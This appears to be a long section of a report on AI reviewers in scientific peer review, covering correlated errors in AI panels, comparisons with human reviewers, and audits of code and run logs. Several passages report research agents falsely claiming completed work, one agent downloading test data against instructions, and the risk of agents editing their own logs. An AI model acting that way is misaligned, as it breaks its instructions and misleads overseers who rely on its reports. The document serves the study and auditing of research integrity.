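The best test of a large panel is in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, which Wei and colleagues released on December 3, 2026. They had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025. The models included Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi. They compared the models' judgments with the recorded human judgments at each stage, from the first reviews to the area chair's decision.

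Individual models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as other humans' scores did, and Kimi K3 did best. But the eight models together were equivalent to only 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. If the models' errors had been no more correlated than people's, the eight should have been equivalent to roughly eight people.

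This fits the formula, under which a panel of eight is equivalent to 2.4 to 3.0 independent reviewers when r is between about 0.24 and 0.33. The match is only approximate because human errors are also correlated, and accounting for that would make the estimated correlation between models somewhat higher.

An "error" in this study is a departure from human ratings, so if all eight models detected a real flaw that the human reviewers had missed, that would count as a shared error. The study is therefore strong evidence that the models make similar judgments, but weaker evidence that those shared judgments are wrong.

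The eight models' combined written comments also missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), the main measure gives no credit for problems that only the AI reviewers found. Some of the human criticisms were probably mistaken or matters of taste, and human reviewers also miss many of one another's points. So the models may not have missed a third of the real flaws, but their comments clearly could not replace the human ones.

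### Letting the reviewers talk

At a conference, reviewers can read each other's reviews, and one who has found a fatal flaw can persuade the others, so discussion might correct some of the panel's errors. Wei and colleagues found that when AI reviewers read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

Suppose two models score a paper 5 and 8, then discuss it and change their scores to 6 and 7. The gap between them shrinks from three points to one, so anyone who treats agreement as a sign of confidence will trust the average more, even though it is 6.5 both times.

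The shared errors also persisted in the last stage, when models acted as area chairs. Newsroom America reports that all nine AI area chairs disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. In one case, all nine read the AI reviews and recommended accepting a paper that the conference had rejected, but most recommended rejecting it when they were given the human reviews instead.

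That comparison somewhat favours the human reviews, because the conferences made their decisions after reading them. An AI area chair with the same information would be likely to reach the same decision, right or wrong. The AI area chairs' unanimity is more informative, because on about one paper in nine they all disagreed with the conference's decision, and using as many as nine of them would not have produced a single vote for it.

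Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the panel had missed and discouraging the models from conforming. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores. A remedy might have done one or the other, but a panel needs both, since reviewers can easily become more independent by becoming more erratic. The evidence supports the researchers' conclusion that AI reviews are useful for raising concerns, but that conferences shouldn't rely on a full AI panel to score papers without a person involved.

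The same problem could affect human reviewers who consult AI. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) measured how often reviews of the same ICLR paper made the same criticism. For sets of three reviews, this overlap rose from 12.2% in 2026 to 22.0% in 2027. The overall similarity of the reviews' text barely changed, so the increase was in the points they made. More AI use is a plausible cause, but a trend over two years doesn't prove it, and reviews also overlap when reviewers find the same real flaw.

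*Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* (2026) suggests that journals with two human reviewers should show an AI report to only one of them. If both see it, they may copy its mistakes and investigate the same parts of the paper. Showing it to one still gives the editor the benefit of the report, along with an independent opinion. This works only if the other reviewer doesn't privately ask a chatbot, and the ICML survey suggests that many would.

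### Collecting comments instead of averaging scores

Panels of AI reviewers look much better when they pool their comments. The best single system in Litvak's test found 71 of the 100 planted errors. The general-purpose models together found 91, and adding the two commercial services brought the total to 93.

Pooling can work when averaging doesn't. For example, suppose a paper has a serious flaw that each AI reviewer independently has a 30% chance of noticing. Reviewers who notice it score the paper 3, and the others score it 7. The paper passes if its average score is at least 5.5.

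| Reviewers | Chance that the paper passes on its average score | Chance that at least one reviewer reports the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 78% | 66% |
| 8 | 81% | 94% |
| 100 | 95% | Almost 100% |

The expected average score is 5.8 however many reviewers there are, because each extra reviewer is as likely as the last to miss the flaw. Adding reviewers brings the average closer to 5.8, which is above the pass mark, so the paper becomes more likely to pass. The chance that at least one reviewer has found the flaw also approaches 100%. If only one of eight reviewers raises a good objection, that review counts for just an eighth of the average score, but the objection still appears when someone collects the comments.

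Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different errors. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times each and found that the extra runs caught no additional errors. The gain came from using different models. If the eleven systems in Litvak's main results missed errors independently, the chance that all of them would miss a given error would be about 1 in 6,500, the product of their miss rates. Together they should have found all 100 errors, but all of them missed the same seven omissions. These omissions are a shared blind spot, meaning flaws that several reviewers miss because they err in similar ways.

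Pooling also produces a very long list. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates. GPT-5.5 made only 512 of these, and the other ten systems made another 3,129 in finding the last 22 errors. Litvak found that the gains levelled off quickly as systems were added, so nobody would need to use all eleven, but someone would still have to decide which comments are right.

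Adding reviewers increases false alarms as well as the number of real flaws found. If each reviewer has a 5% chance of raising a false but serious objection to a sound paper, and their mistakes are independent, about 34% of sound papers will receive at least one such objection from eight reviewers. A conference that rejected every paper with a serious objection would lose all of those papers, compared with 5% of sound papers if it used one reviewer.

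Somebody has to check the reviewers' objections before acting on them. Checking an objection is often easier than finding it, because a specific objection points to something in the paper. If a reviewer writes that 1,000 training examples can't all be different when only 324 expressions are possible, anyone can check that, whether one reviewer raised it or eight did. A score of 7 can't be checked this way because it doesn't point to anything in the paper, and that is still true if eight reviewers give the same score.

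Pooling worked much better in Litvak's test than in Wei and colleagues' study, where even eight models left out a third or more of the human reviewers' criticisms. Litvak counted only planted mistakes, while conference reviewers also criticise a paper's originality, importance and choice of experiments. A panel of AI reviewers may be good at finding definite errors and still leave out much of what a human reviewer would say.

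## AI reviewers compared with human reviewers

Even the best AI reviewers miss a fifth or more of planted errors, and AI reviewers on a panel tend to miss the same ones. Human reviewers also miss a lot, and the strongest recent evidence suggests that AI reviewers now write better comments than good human experts. The evidence on accept decisions is much less favourable to AI.

### How often people notice an inserted flaw

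Only one of 79 human reviews mentioned an inserted flaw in an experiment by Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and collaborators. Shah describes the design in his slides for NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025). The team wrote a paper and made three variants, each with one major error in a claimed key contribution. The errors were in the main text, which reviewers are expected to read. With the organisers' cooperation, the team put the variants through the normal review process of a leading machine-learning conference between 2022 and 2024.

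According to *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity* (Makkuni, 2025), which reports on a talk by Shah, 54 of the 79 reviewers didn't comment on the part with the error, 19 thought it was sound and one wrote that it looked "really fishy". That leaves five unaccounted for. Makkuni also applies these figures to the most blatant of the three errors, while Shah's slides seem to give 79 as the total for all the variants. On both readings, almost none of the reviewers noticed the error in the paper they were given.

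One in 79 is about 1%, but with so few reviews the true rate could be as high as 7%. A bigger uncertainty is that all the reviews concerned versions of a single paper, which Shah lists as an important limitation. GPT-4, a model from 2023, found one of the errors consistently and another only sometimes, when prompted to look in the right place. It never found the third. It still did better on this paper than nearly all the human reviewers.

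Reviewers who report few errors may still reach the right verdict. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *British Medical Journal*, once sent 300 reviewers a paper with eight inserted errors, and none found more than five. One reviewer later explained in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that, after listing three fatal flaws, they had called the paper unpublishable and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted. That review identified at most three of the eight errors, but one fatal flaw was enough to reject the paper.

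### The strongest case for AI reviews

King and Worthington compared AI reviews with unusually good human ones. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a service developed at Harvard that pays outside experts to comment on academics' drafts before they go to a journal. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality. The sample covers every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, which makes 124 papers and 134 human reviews. The comparison worked like this:

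1. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each anonymised paper under two conditions. In one, it had the same guidelines as the human reviewers and no tools. In the other, it had a prompt written for the purpose and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.
2. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, decided which topics were relevant to each paper, so that a paper without figures wasn't judged on its figures.
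3. GPT-5.5 compared the AI and human reviews blind, both overall and on the relevant topics.
4. Former editors of major journals judged a sample of the pairs.

The AI reviews did much better than the human reviews on every criterion. They cited no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews.

King and Worthington tested whether the criticisms were true by checking each review's claims against the manuscript. This would catch a reviewer who misread a table or said an analysis was missing when it was there. It works less well for criticisms that depend on outside knowledge, such as whether a statistical method is reliable for small samples.

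An AI judge may also prefer AI-written text. King and Worthington tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. Choosing a judge from another company gives limited protection, because models from different companies tend to make similar judgments. The former editors' verdicts are the most independent support for the result.

The main limitation of King and Worthington's study is that no one was deciding whether to accept a paper. RapidPeer tells reviewers to help the author revise a draft, not to focus on whether it meets a journal's standard. The study also didn't measure whether the revised papers were better. It is strong evidence that a leading model can give authors better comments than well-paid experts do, but it provides little evidence about how well a model would decide which papers to accept.

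### Criticisms judged one at a time

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from three AI reviewers that have since been superseded. A criticism was "fully positive" if it was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence.

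| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Fully positive criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but more of their correct criticisms mattered. GPT-5.2's lead over the best human in the last column is statistically significant, while the other two models' leads could be due to chance. The best human is a demanding standard, because the scientists picked that reviewer after reading the reviews.

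However, the AI reviewers could make no more than five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit. Kim, Yoon and colleagues call this a stricter bar for the AI, but it probably raised the AI's percentages, because a reviewer limited to five points has reason to leave out minor ones. The scientists gave 544 fully positive ratings to criticisms by the best human reviewers and 259 to those by GPT-5.2. An author would get about twice as many good points from the best human, along with more weak ones.

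The AI reviewers also repeated one another. Among pairs of criticisms from two different AI reviewers, 21% made the same point, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. The human reviewers' longer lists exaggerate this gap, since long lists produce many pairs that don't match. Allowing for length, a criticism by one AI reviewer had on average about 0.9 matches in another AI's review, compared with about 0.3 between two human reviewers.

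A single AI reviewer raised about 27% of a given human reviewer's points, and a second human reviewer raised 26%. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and 82% of those were correct. Adding one AI review to a human panel therefore seems worthwhile. The case for replacing all the human reviewers is weaker, because the three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the human criticisms.

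### AI reviews at a real conference

AAAI-26 ran the largest trial of adding an AI review to human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which examined each paper in five stages, from its overall story to its correctness and significance. The system could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work, and it criticised and revised its own draft. It reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 each. The AI reviews were labelled and gave no score or recommendation, and none replaced a human reviewer.

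The organisers then surveyed authors, reviewers and chairs, and received 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest differences were for identifying technical errors (0.67) and raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). Respondents thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors and unhelpful suggestions.

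Overall, 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Among reviewers and chairs, 47% agreed that the AI had found problems a human would have struggled to find, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

These are volunteers' opinions about reviews they knew to be AI-written. Authors submitted only 575 responses about AI reviews, which cover at most 2.5% of the papers. People can also be poor judges of reviews. In an experiment described in Shah's slides, researchers padded reviews with useless text, and the average rating rose from 3.73 to 4.29 out of 7. Some AAAI respondents complained that the AI reviews were too long, but the length may still have made the reviews seem thorough.

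Shah also reports that authors rate positive reviews more highly, which could have favoured AI reviews that gave no score. Biswas and colleagues partly address this concern by reporting that authors rated the AI reviews as more thorough than the human ones whether their papers were accepted or rejected.

### What the ICML experiment can show

The organisers of ICML 2026 randomised whether reviewers worked under a ban on language models or a policy that permitted their use. People were responsible for all the reviews, so the experiment tests whether letting reviewers use AI affects decisions, not how AI reviewers compare with human ones. Kim and colleagues found almost no effect on decisions, with 27.0% of papers accepted under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive policy. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly higher.

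The most precise comparison uses 940 papers that had reviewers from both randomised groups. Average scores differed by 0.002 on a scale from 1 to 6, with a margin of error of about 0.07. But the policy changed reviewers' behaviour less than the organisers intended. Pangram's detector classified 48% of sampled reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35% under the permissive policy.

Suppose having a model write part of a review raises the review's score by half a point. If the policy led to this in 13% of reviews, the average score would rise by only about 0.06, which is within the margin of error. The experiment suggests that ICML's decisions would have been much the same under either rule, but it doesn't show that AI reviewers would make the same decisions as people.

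### Results that favour people

Studies comparing AI and human reviewers have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, a medical journal, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied substantive points than ChatGPT did. They also cite a study at a cardiology journal, where two editors judged reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which reviews were written by AI. The AI reviews, which came from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, got better marks than the human ones on five of the editors' seven criteria.

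Human scores also seem to predict a committee's decision better than AI scores do. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had at least one human review and one AI-written review. When an accepted paper was compared with a rejected one, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time, where chance is 50%.

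This comparison favours the human reviewers somewhat. Most of the papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones, which makes the human average steadier. Area chairs also had both kinds of score when they decided, and may have given less weight to reviews that looked AI-written. But the AI reviewers that Baumann and colleagues ran themselves on 60 papers were clearly lenient. The average score was 7.3 from a reviewer based on GPT and 6.1 from one based on Claude, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers.

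### Critical flaws in PRISM

A benchmark called PRISM seems to show an AI reviewer finding twice as many serious flaws as people. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested five AI reviewing systems on 600 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. These are some of the results for critical flaws, such as errors of method or faulty proofs:

| Reviewer | Share of critical flaws found |
|---|---|
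| Reviewer2 | 0.644 |
| DeepReview | 0.349 |
| Human reviewers | 0.311 |
| CycleReviewer | 0.223 |

Nobody knows how many flaws these papers contain, so Phan and colleagues collected the criticisms made by human and AI reviewers, had a language model discard the invalid ones, and treated the rest as the full list. For example, if a human reviewer raises three valid critical flaws, an AI reviewer raises six, and one flaw appears in both reviews, the list has eight flaws. The human scores 38% and the AI 75%.

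False criticisms don't lower a reviewer's score, so a reviewer that raises many points has an advantage. If the judge wrongly accepts one of the AI's criticisms, the AI's score rises and the human's falls. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model that probably makes such mistakes fairly often. So 0.644 is good evidence that Reviewer2 raised many plausible serious criticisms that the human reviewers didn't, but it doesn't mean the system found 64% of the serious flaws.

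PRISM also measured depth, judgments of originality, the ordering of criticisms, and constructiveness. No system matched the human reviewers on all of these measures, and Phan and colleagues recommend using AI reviewers to supplement human reviewers.

### Errors in mathematics papers

The search for counterexamples in arXiv mathematics papers, which Tim Gehrunger describes in Proofs and Prompts, gives another measure of what AI review can do. GPT-6.1 Sol did the searching, and these are the results by severity:

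| Most serious problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Edge case: clear intent, but a literal gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |

Two of the newer papers had a major error, compared with about eight expected at the earlier rate. A number this low would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Minor errors also became rarer.

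Gehrunger thinks the drop probably comes from authors checking their drafts with AI. If so, AI review is already improving the mathematical literature, which would be stronger evidence of its value than any rating of its comments. Another possible explanation Gehrunger gives is that more of the recent papers are partly AI-generated, and a model may find it harder to spot errors in an AI-generated argument. In that case, the papers may contain more errors than the search found. Both explanations could be true, and the data can't separate them.

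Most of these papers had probably not been through journal review when they were posted, so the figures don't compare AI with referees.

### Better comments and looser decisions

AI reviewers can write better comments than people and still let through more bad papers. Suppose a conference receives 20 unsound papers, and consider two ways of reviewing them:

- A human committee notices the flaw in 10% of them and rejects those papers. It accepts 27% of the rest, about the same share as ICML accepts overall.
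- An AI reviewer notices the flaw in 60% but passes 40% of those papers anyway. It accepts 66% of the rest, the rate at which Sakana's Automated Reviewer accepted real submissions.

| | Human committee | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws noticed | 2 | 12 |
| Papers accepted despite a noticed flaw | 0 | 5 |
| Papers accepted with the flaw unnoticed | 5 | 5 |
| Unsound papers accepted | 5 | 10 |

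The AI reviewer notices six times as many flaws as the human reviewer but accepts twice as many unsound papers. The 40% is an assumption, but it is realistic because Jiang and colleagues found that o3 passed between a quarter and a half of the fabricated papers whose integrity it had questioned.

The human committee does better here only because it rejects most papers, sound or not. It rejects most of the unsound ones for reasons other than their flaws. An AI reviewer with the same detection rate could be much safer than the committee if the conference rejected every paper with a confirmed flaw and accepted only 27% of the others. The conference would then accept about two of the unsound papers. The outcome depends on the pass mark and on whether anyone acts on the comments, and studies that only rate comments don't test either.

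Those studies also used papers by people who were presumably reporting real work. King and Worthington's sample consists of drafts that academics wanted help with, and the 82 *Nature*-family papers were all later published. Checking a review against the manuscript can't reveal fabrication, because a reviewer who writes that the main table shows a clear improvement describes the manuscript correctly even if the results are invented.

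None of these studies gave the same fabricated papers to human and AI reviewers, so they don't show that people would do better with such papers. The closest comparison on AI-written papers is Agents4Science, where the human experts were probably harsher than the AI panel. But human reviewers passed Sakana's unsound workshop paper.

### Findings that conflict

Studies conflict most clearly on how often reviewers are wrong. King and Worthington found that AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. In the *Nature*-family study, 14% to 18% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were incorrect, compared with 8% for the best human reviewers. AAAI respondents also thought the AI reviews contained more errors. The difference between comments and decisions doesn't explain this conflict, because King and Worthington and the *Nature*-family study both measured the accuracy of comments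 on human-written papers. Their findings can't both hold for AI reviewers in general.

Newer models may explain part of the gap. King and Worthington used Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting, while Kim, Yoon and colleagues used Opus 4.5 and models of a similar age. King and Worthington also checked claims against the manuscript, whereas Kim, Yoon and colleagues asked scientists from the relevant subfield, who could also recognise a criticism that misunderstood how their field works. Limited knowledge of a subfield's methods was one of the AI reviewers' most common weaknesses in that second study. Having the same scientists rate reviews by Opus 4.8 would show how much of the gap is due to the model.

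The *BMJ Open* result also conflicts with King and Worthington's finding that AI was better on every measure, and with most of the editors' ratings at the cardiology journal. Different versions of ChatGPT or different prompts could explain the conflict. The three studies also measured different things, and a review that makes fewer distinct points can still get a higher rating from an editor.

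## Checking the code, data and logs behind a paper

Reviewers who see only the manuscript can't tell whether the experiments happened as described. With the paper's artifacts, they often can. When Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for four common faults, its accuracy rose from chance level to 74% once it had the code and logs. The available checks run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Check | What the checker needs | What it can catch | What it misses | Main cost |
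|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching claims to code and results | Paper, code, result files | Wrong numbers, methods that the code doesn't implement | Files that are all false in the same way | One careful reading, usually by a model |
| Reading run logs | A record of every run | Unreported attempts, use of test data | Anything done outside the record | Keeping a complete, orderly record |
| Rerunning the code | Working code, data, hardware | Results that the code doesn't produce | Faulty code that gives the same result every time | Up to the cost of the original experiments |
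| Independent replication | A clear description, new code, ideally new data | Bugs and lucky results | Faults in the design that the replication copies | A second research project |
| Formal proof | A theorem and proof in a language that a computer can check | Any invalid step | A formal statement that means something other than intended | Writing out every step |

### Matching the paper to its code and results

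*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 real mismatches between papers and their code, mostly in machine learning. Users of the code had reported some of them, and people trying to reproduce the papers had found the rest. The best of 22 models found 46.7% of them. In a closer check of 20 papers, though, about 95% of the mismatches that Gemini 2.5 Pro reported were real, as were 88% of GPT-5's. Newer models would probably find more, but these figures suggest that reported mismatches are worth checking even though a report of none is weak evidence that the code matches the paper.

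The models had the most trouble when the code did something important that the paper left out. A checker can look for each of the paper's claims in the code. Starting from the code is harder, because code contains many details that no paper needs to mention. *Dude* (2026) describes a system that searches in both directions. It picks out notable steps in the code, drops those with little bearing on the paper's contribution, and checks whether the paper describes the rest correctly.

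Mismatches are very common in agents' work. *Into the Unknown* tested nine recent agents, and 114 of their 135 research submissions failed the integrity checks. The paper didn't match the code in 90 submissions, and 68 contained a false claim that the agent had completed some work.

Part of this check doesn't need a language model. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested a program that traces every number in a report to a line in a results file. Dong took 74 small, correct scientific calculations and put one fault into a copy of each:

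- In 49 copies, the report, results file and log disagreed with one another. The program caught all 49.
- In the other 25, the same false value appeared in all three. The program caught none.

A language model that also read the code caught 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer itself. In one case, it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. Two of the 23 objections were based on wrong calculations. The model also flagged 12 of the 74 unaltered reports, but in eight of those cases it had found real mistakes in Dong's test materials.

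These were small calculations, but a model can't work out by hand what accuracy a neural network will reach after hours of training, so someone who invents a result and writes it into every file could probably get past both checks.

An auditor's instructions also have to state what the code is for. In another of Dong's tests, each program carried out one step of a larger problem. When the instructions presented the whole problem as the task, the auditor flagged 68.7% of the correct programs over eight readings. When they named only the step, it flagged 36.0%, but it also caught fewer of the defective programs, 72.8% instead of 87.7%.

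### Reading the run logs

A complete log shows how a result came about. In the earlier example of ten variants, it would show the nine attempts that the paper left out.

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a record helps. Their research system saves every query, program and result in a structured history. They took 50 claims from one of its reports, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked GPT-5.6-Sol to find the altered ones. The model's F1 score was 0.965 with the history and 0.268 with only the report, where 1 means finding every altered claim with no false alarms. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so without the history the model probably flagged very few.

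The history contradicted every altered claim, so the test measured whether the auditor could look up the right evidence. Queen and colleagues point out that it didn't measure whether the research was correct.

How the record is organised also matters. Auditors did worse with the records of two other systems than with those of Queen and colleagues, who had an interest in their own system coming out best. In one record, the true value of an error rate was buried in the output of a notebook, and only five of nine auditors noticed that the report gave it as 34% instead of 43%. In the other, all three auditors missed the removal of a warning that the same data had been used to choose the model and to evaluate it. The seven planted errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were also omissions.

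An audit agent also found in the history that the research system had downloaded test data despite instructions not to. A reader of the finished paper would have been unlikely to notice this. The team went back to a version from before the download, blocked access and repeated the later work.

Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper. The four who had an audit agent and the full history found 3.5 errors on average, and the four who reviewed the paper and code by hand found 0.25. The difference is large, but the groups were very small. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the history from the effect of the agent, because the second group had neither.

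A log is useful only if it is complete and unaltered. Zhang and colleagues gave their AI reviewers read-only access to each research agent's files so that the reviewers couldn't change the evidence. This doesn't help if the research agent could edit its own log, so it is safest to have separate software write the log.

### Rerunning the code

Many projects can't be rerun. *Beyond the Text* examined 188 code repositories (folders of code and related files) from AutoSOTA, an automated research system. The study excluded 92 of them, 79 because a dataset or trained model was unavailable.

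Thirty-three of the remaining 96 reproduced their reported numbers. But eight of those 33 had code that didn't match the paper, and they would have passed a check that only reran the code. Sakana's workshop paper would probably have passed too, because rerunning its code would have repeated the same mistakes.

A failed rerun doesn't prove that a result is false. One repository listed an image-quality score of 32.24, but the rerun gave 30.66. The file that should have held the trained model was a web page, so the auditor could run only part of the process. The auditor recorded the case as "blocked" and made no accusation.

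The researchers built an auditor called ReAgent, which reads the code and then runs it. They compared its reading stage with OpenAI's Codex and with an adapted version of an earlier auditing method. All three used GPT-5.4. The published rates imply these counts:

| Auditor | Repositories with a mismatch that it flagged (of 28) | Consistent repositories that it flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 |
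| Codex | 19 | 47 |
| Earlier method, adapted | 28 | 66 |

The adapted method found all 28 mismatches, but it flagged almost every repository. ReAgent flagged far fewer and judged 75 of the 96 repositories correctly. An auditor that flagged nothing would have judged 68 correctly but missed every mismatch.

### The Agents4Science audits

The Agents4Science conference also had an AI agent audit submitted code. Its list of papers, *Paper Submissions*, has a column for the results. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, audited submissions 157, 197 and 284. It examined the files and wrote a report with an overall rating for each.

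Bianchi and colleagues don't mention these audits in their account of the conference, so they don't report how many there were or what share were rated high risk. That share would be hard to interpret anyway, because the ratings don't follow a single scale. Submission 284 was rated "high" risk, submission 197 "medium" risk and submission 157 a "medium-high concern".

Audit 284 shows what this kind of check does well and badly. Claude Code audited the submission for *BadScientist*, the study in which GPT-5 wrote fabricated papers for AI reviewers to judge. It noted that the submission contained no experimental results, only a link to an outside website where the files could change or disappear. It also found no code for calculating the reported acceptance rates. These gaps are real, and someone who read only the paper wouldn't have known about them.

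But the auditor gave equal weight to a false alarm. The code used models called "gpt-5", "o3", "o4-mini" and "gpt-4.1", and the auditor wrote that these didn't exist "as of January 2025". The audit dates from October 2025, when the conference had just used GPT-5 as a reviewer. The auditor had relied on outdated knowledge, and it suggested that the authors explain whether the names were typos. A web search would have shown that the models existed. The other two audits are dated 2024, a year before the conference, which looks like the same kind of mistake.

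The missing results may justify a high-risk rating by themselves, but the rating alone doesn't show how much of it came from the false alarm. The study won a best paper award despite the rating, but the audit took place eight days before the conference, so the organisers may already have made their decision. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, written by the developers of another accepted paper, reports that their paper passed a code audit, which suggests that the audits played some part in the review.

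*FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, is a more systematic audit. Their program lists the numerical results in a paper, looks for contradictions in the code and logs, and runs the experiments if reading isn't enough to decide. They call every contradiction a "fabrication", even if it comes from a bug or a wrong formula, so their figures include much more than invented experiments.

An audit covered all 27 accepted Agents4Science papers with available code, and 27 rejected ones. It found at least one contradicted result in 59% of the accepted papers and 81% of the rejected ones. One submission reported a success rate of 85.5%, supposedly the share of trials in which a system reached its goal, but its code generated that figure by adding random noise to 0.85.

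The program confirmed about 20% of the results in the accepted papers, contradicted about 12%, and couldn't determine whether the remaining 68% were right or wrong.

The conference's AI reviewers had raised concerns about just 13.8% of the contradicted results. When they noticed a problem, it was usually because the paper contradicted itself.

Human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 contradictions that the program found in a sample of 30 papers, a precision of 98.6%. Chen and colleagues didn't measure what share of the real contradictions it found, but a second test gives a rough upper limit. When the program used Codex instead of Claude Code, it found 337 contradictions in the same papers, and the experts confirmed 270. If the two versions counted results in the same way, the Claude Code version found at most 53% of the real contradictions. The true rates at Agents4Science are therefore probably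 higher than those Chen and colleagues report.

Newer systems can do much better. The program contradicted only 0.4% of the results in 30 papers by FARS, a fully automated research system from 2026. *FARS* (2026) also audits the system's papers against their artifacts. It states that current automated reviewers aren't designed to detect problems such as unverifiable results.

### Independent replication

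In a replication, someone else repeats the work without relying on the original code. If they also collect new data, they can expose a lucky result even when nobody logged the failed attempts.

AI agents can already do part of this checking. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents write new analysis code for 48 social science papers that people had already confirmed as reproducible. For the three best agents, the new estimates had the same sign as the originals more than 85% of the time and fell within the original 95% confidence intervals more than 70% of the time.

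This is a good result for the agents, but it also means they often failed to match findings that people had reproduced. A failed replication by an agent is therefore only weak evidence against a paper, though it is a reason to look more closely. Rewriting the analysis also can't show whether the original researchers collected their data properly.

### Formal proof

Mathematicians can accept a result without anyone finding the argument persuasive. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI.

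The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small core program accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier steps, so nobody had to referee the proof by hand, which would have been impossible at that length. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, Lean's community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks.

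People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions. But they only have to read the statement and its definitions, which are far shorter than the proof.

Most empirical claims can't be checked by computer the way a formal proof can, because their truth depends on the world and doesn't follow from axioms by fixed rules. A computer can confirm that a program produced the reported accuracy, but not that the data were representative, the comparison was fair or the method will work elsewhere.

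Some parts of an empirical paper can be checked mechanically. For example, a few lines of code could have counted how many of the workshop paper's test expressions also appeared in its training data.

### Rules that connect warnings to decisions

A check protects a venue only if someone acts on the result. A venue could hold any paper flagged for integrity until a named person has examined the warning and overridden it. This would deal with concern-acceptance conflicts, because a high average score would no longer be enough to get a flagged paper accepted.

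CrossAudit, the software that Dong tested, has a version of this rule. If a fixed check fails, the work can't pass, whatever the language model's output. If only the model flags a problem, the software either blocks the work or refers it to a person, depending on the project's settings. Dong's experiments measured how many faults the checks detect, so they don't show whether the rule improves decisions. Bianchi and colleagues don't describe such a rule at Agents4Science.

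How well the rule works depends on the detector. In *BadScientist*, the rule would have sent at most about half of the fabricated papers in any set to a person, and the rest would have been accepted or rejected on their scores.

False alarms are the other problem. If 5 of every 100 papers at a conference didn't match their code, an auditor with ReAgent's error rates would flag about 4 of those 5 and about 22 of the other 95. Only about one flag in six would be correct, so rejecting flagged papers automatically would be unfair to many authors. Having a person check them is more reasonable, especially if the warning includes the file and line that caused it.

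The rule would also have to cover missing artifacts. Otherwise, authors could avoid a warning by withholding their code or linking to results that nobody can check.

Disclosure is more widely used. Agents4Science required two checklists, one on methods and ethics and one on how much of the work AI had done. ICLR's main conference also requires authors to disclose their use of AI. There is little evidence that disclosure prevents errors. Chen and colleagues audited 54 Agents4Science papers and found at least one contradicted result in 70% of them, although the rate might have been higher without the checklists. Authors also can't disclose problems they don't know about, such as an invented success rate in code they never read.

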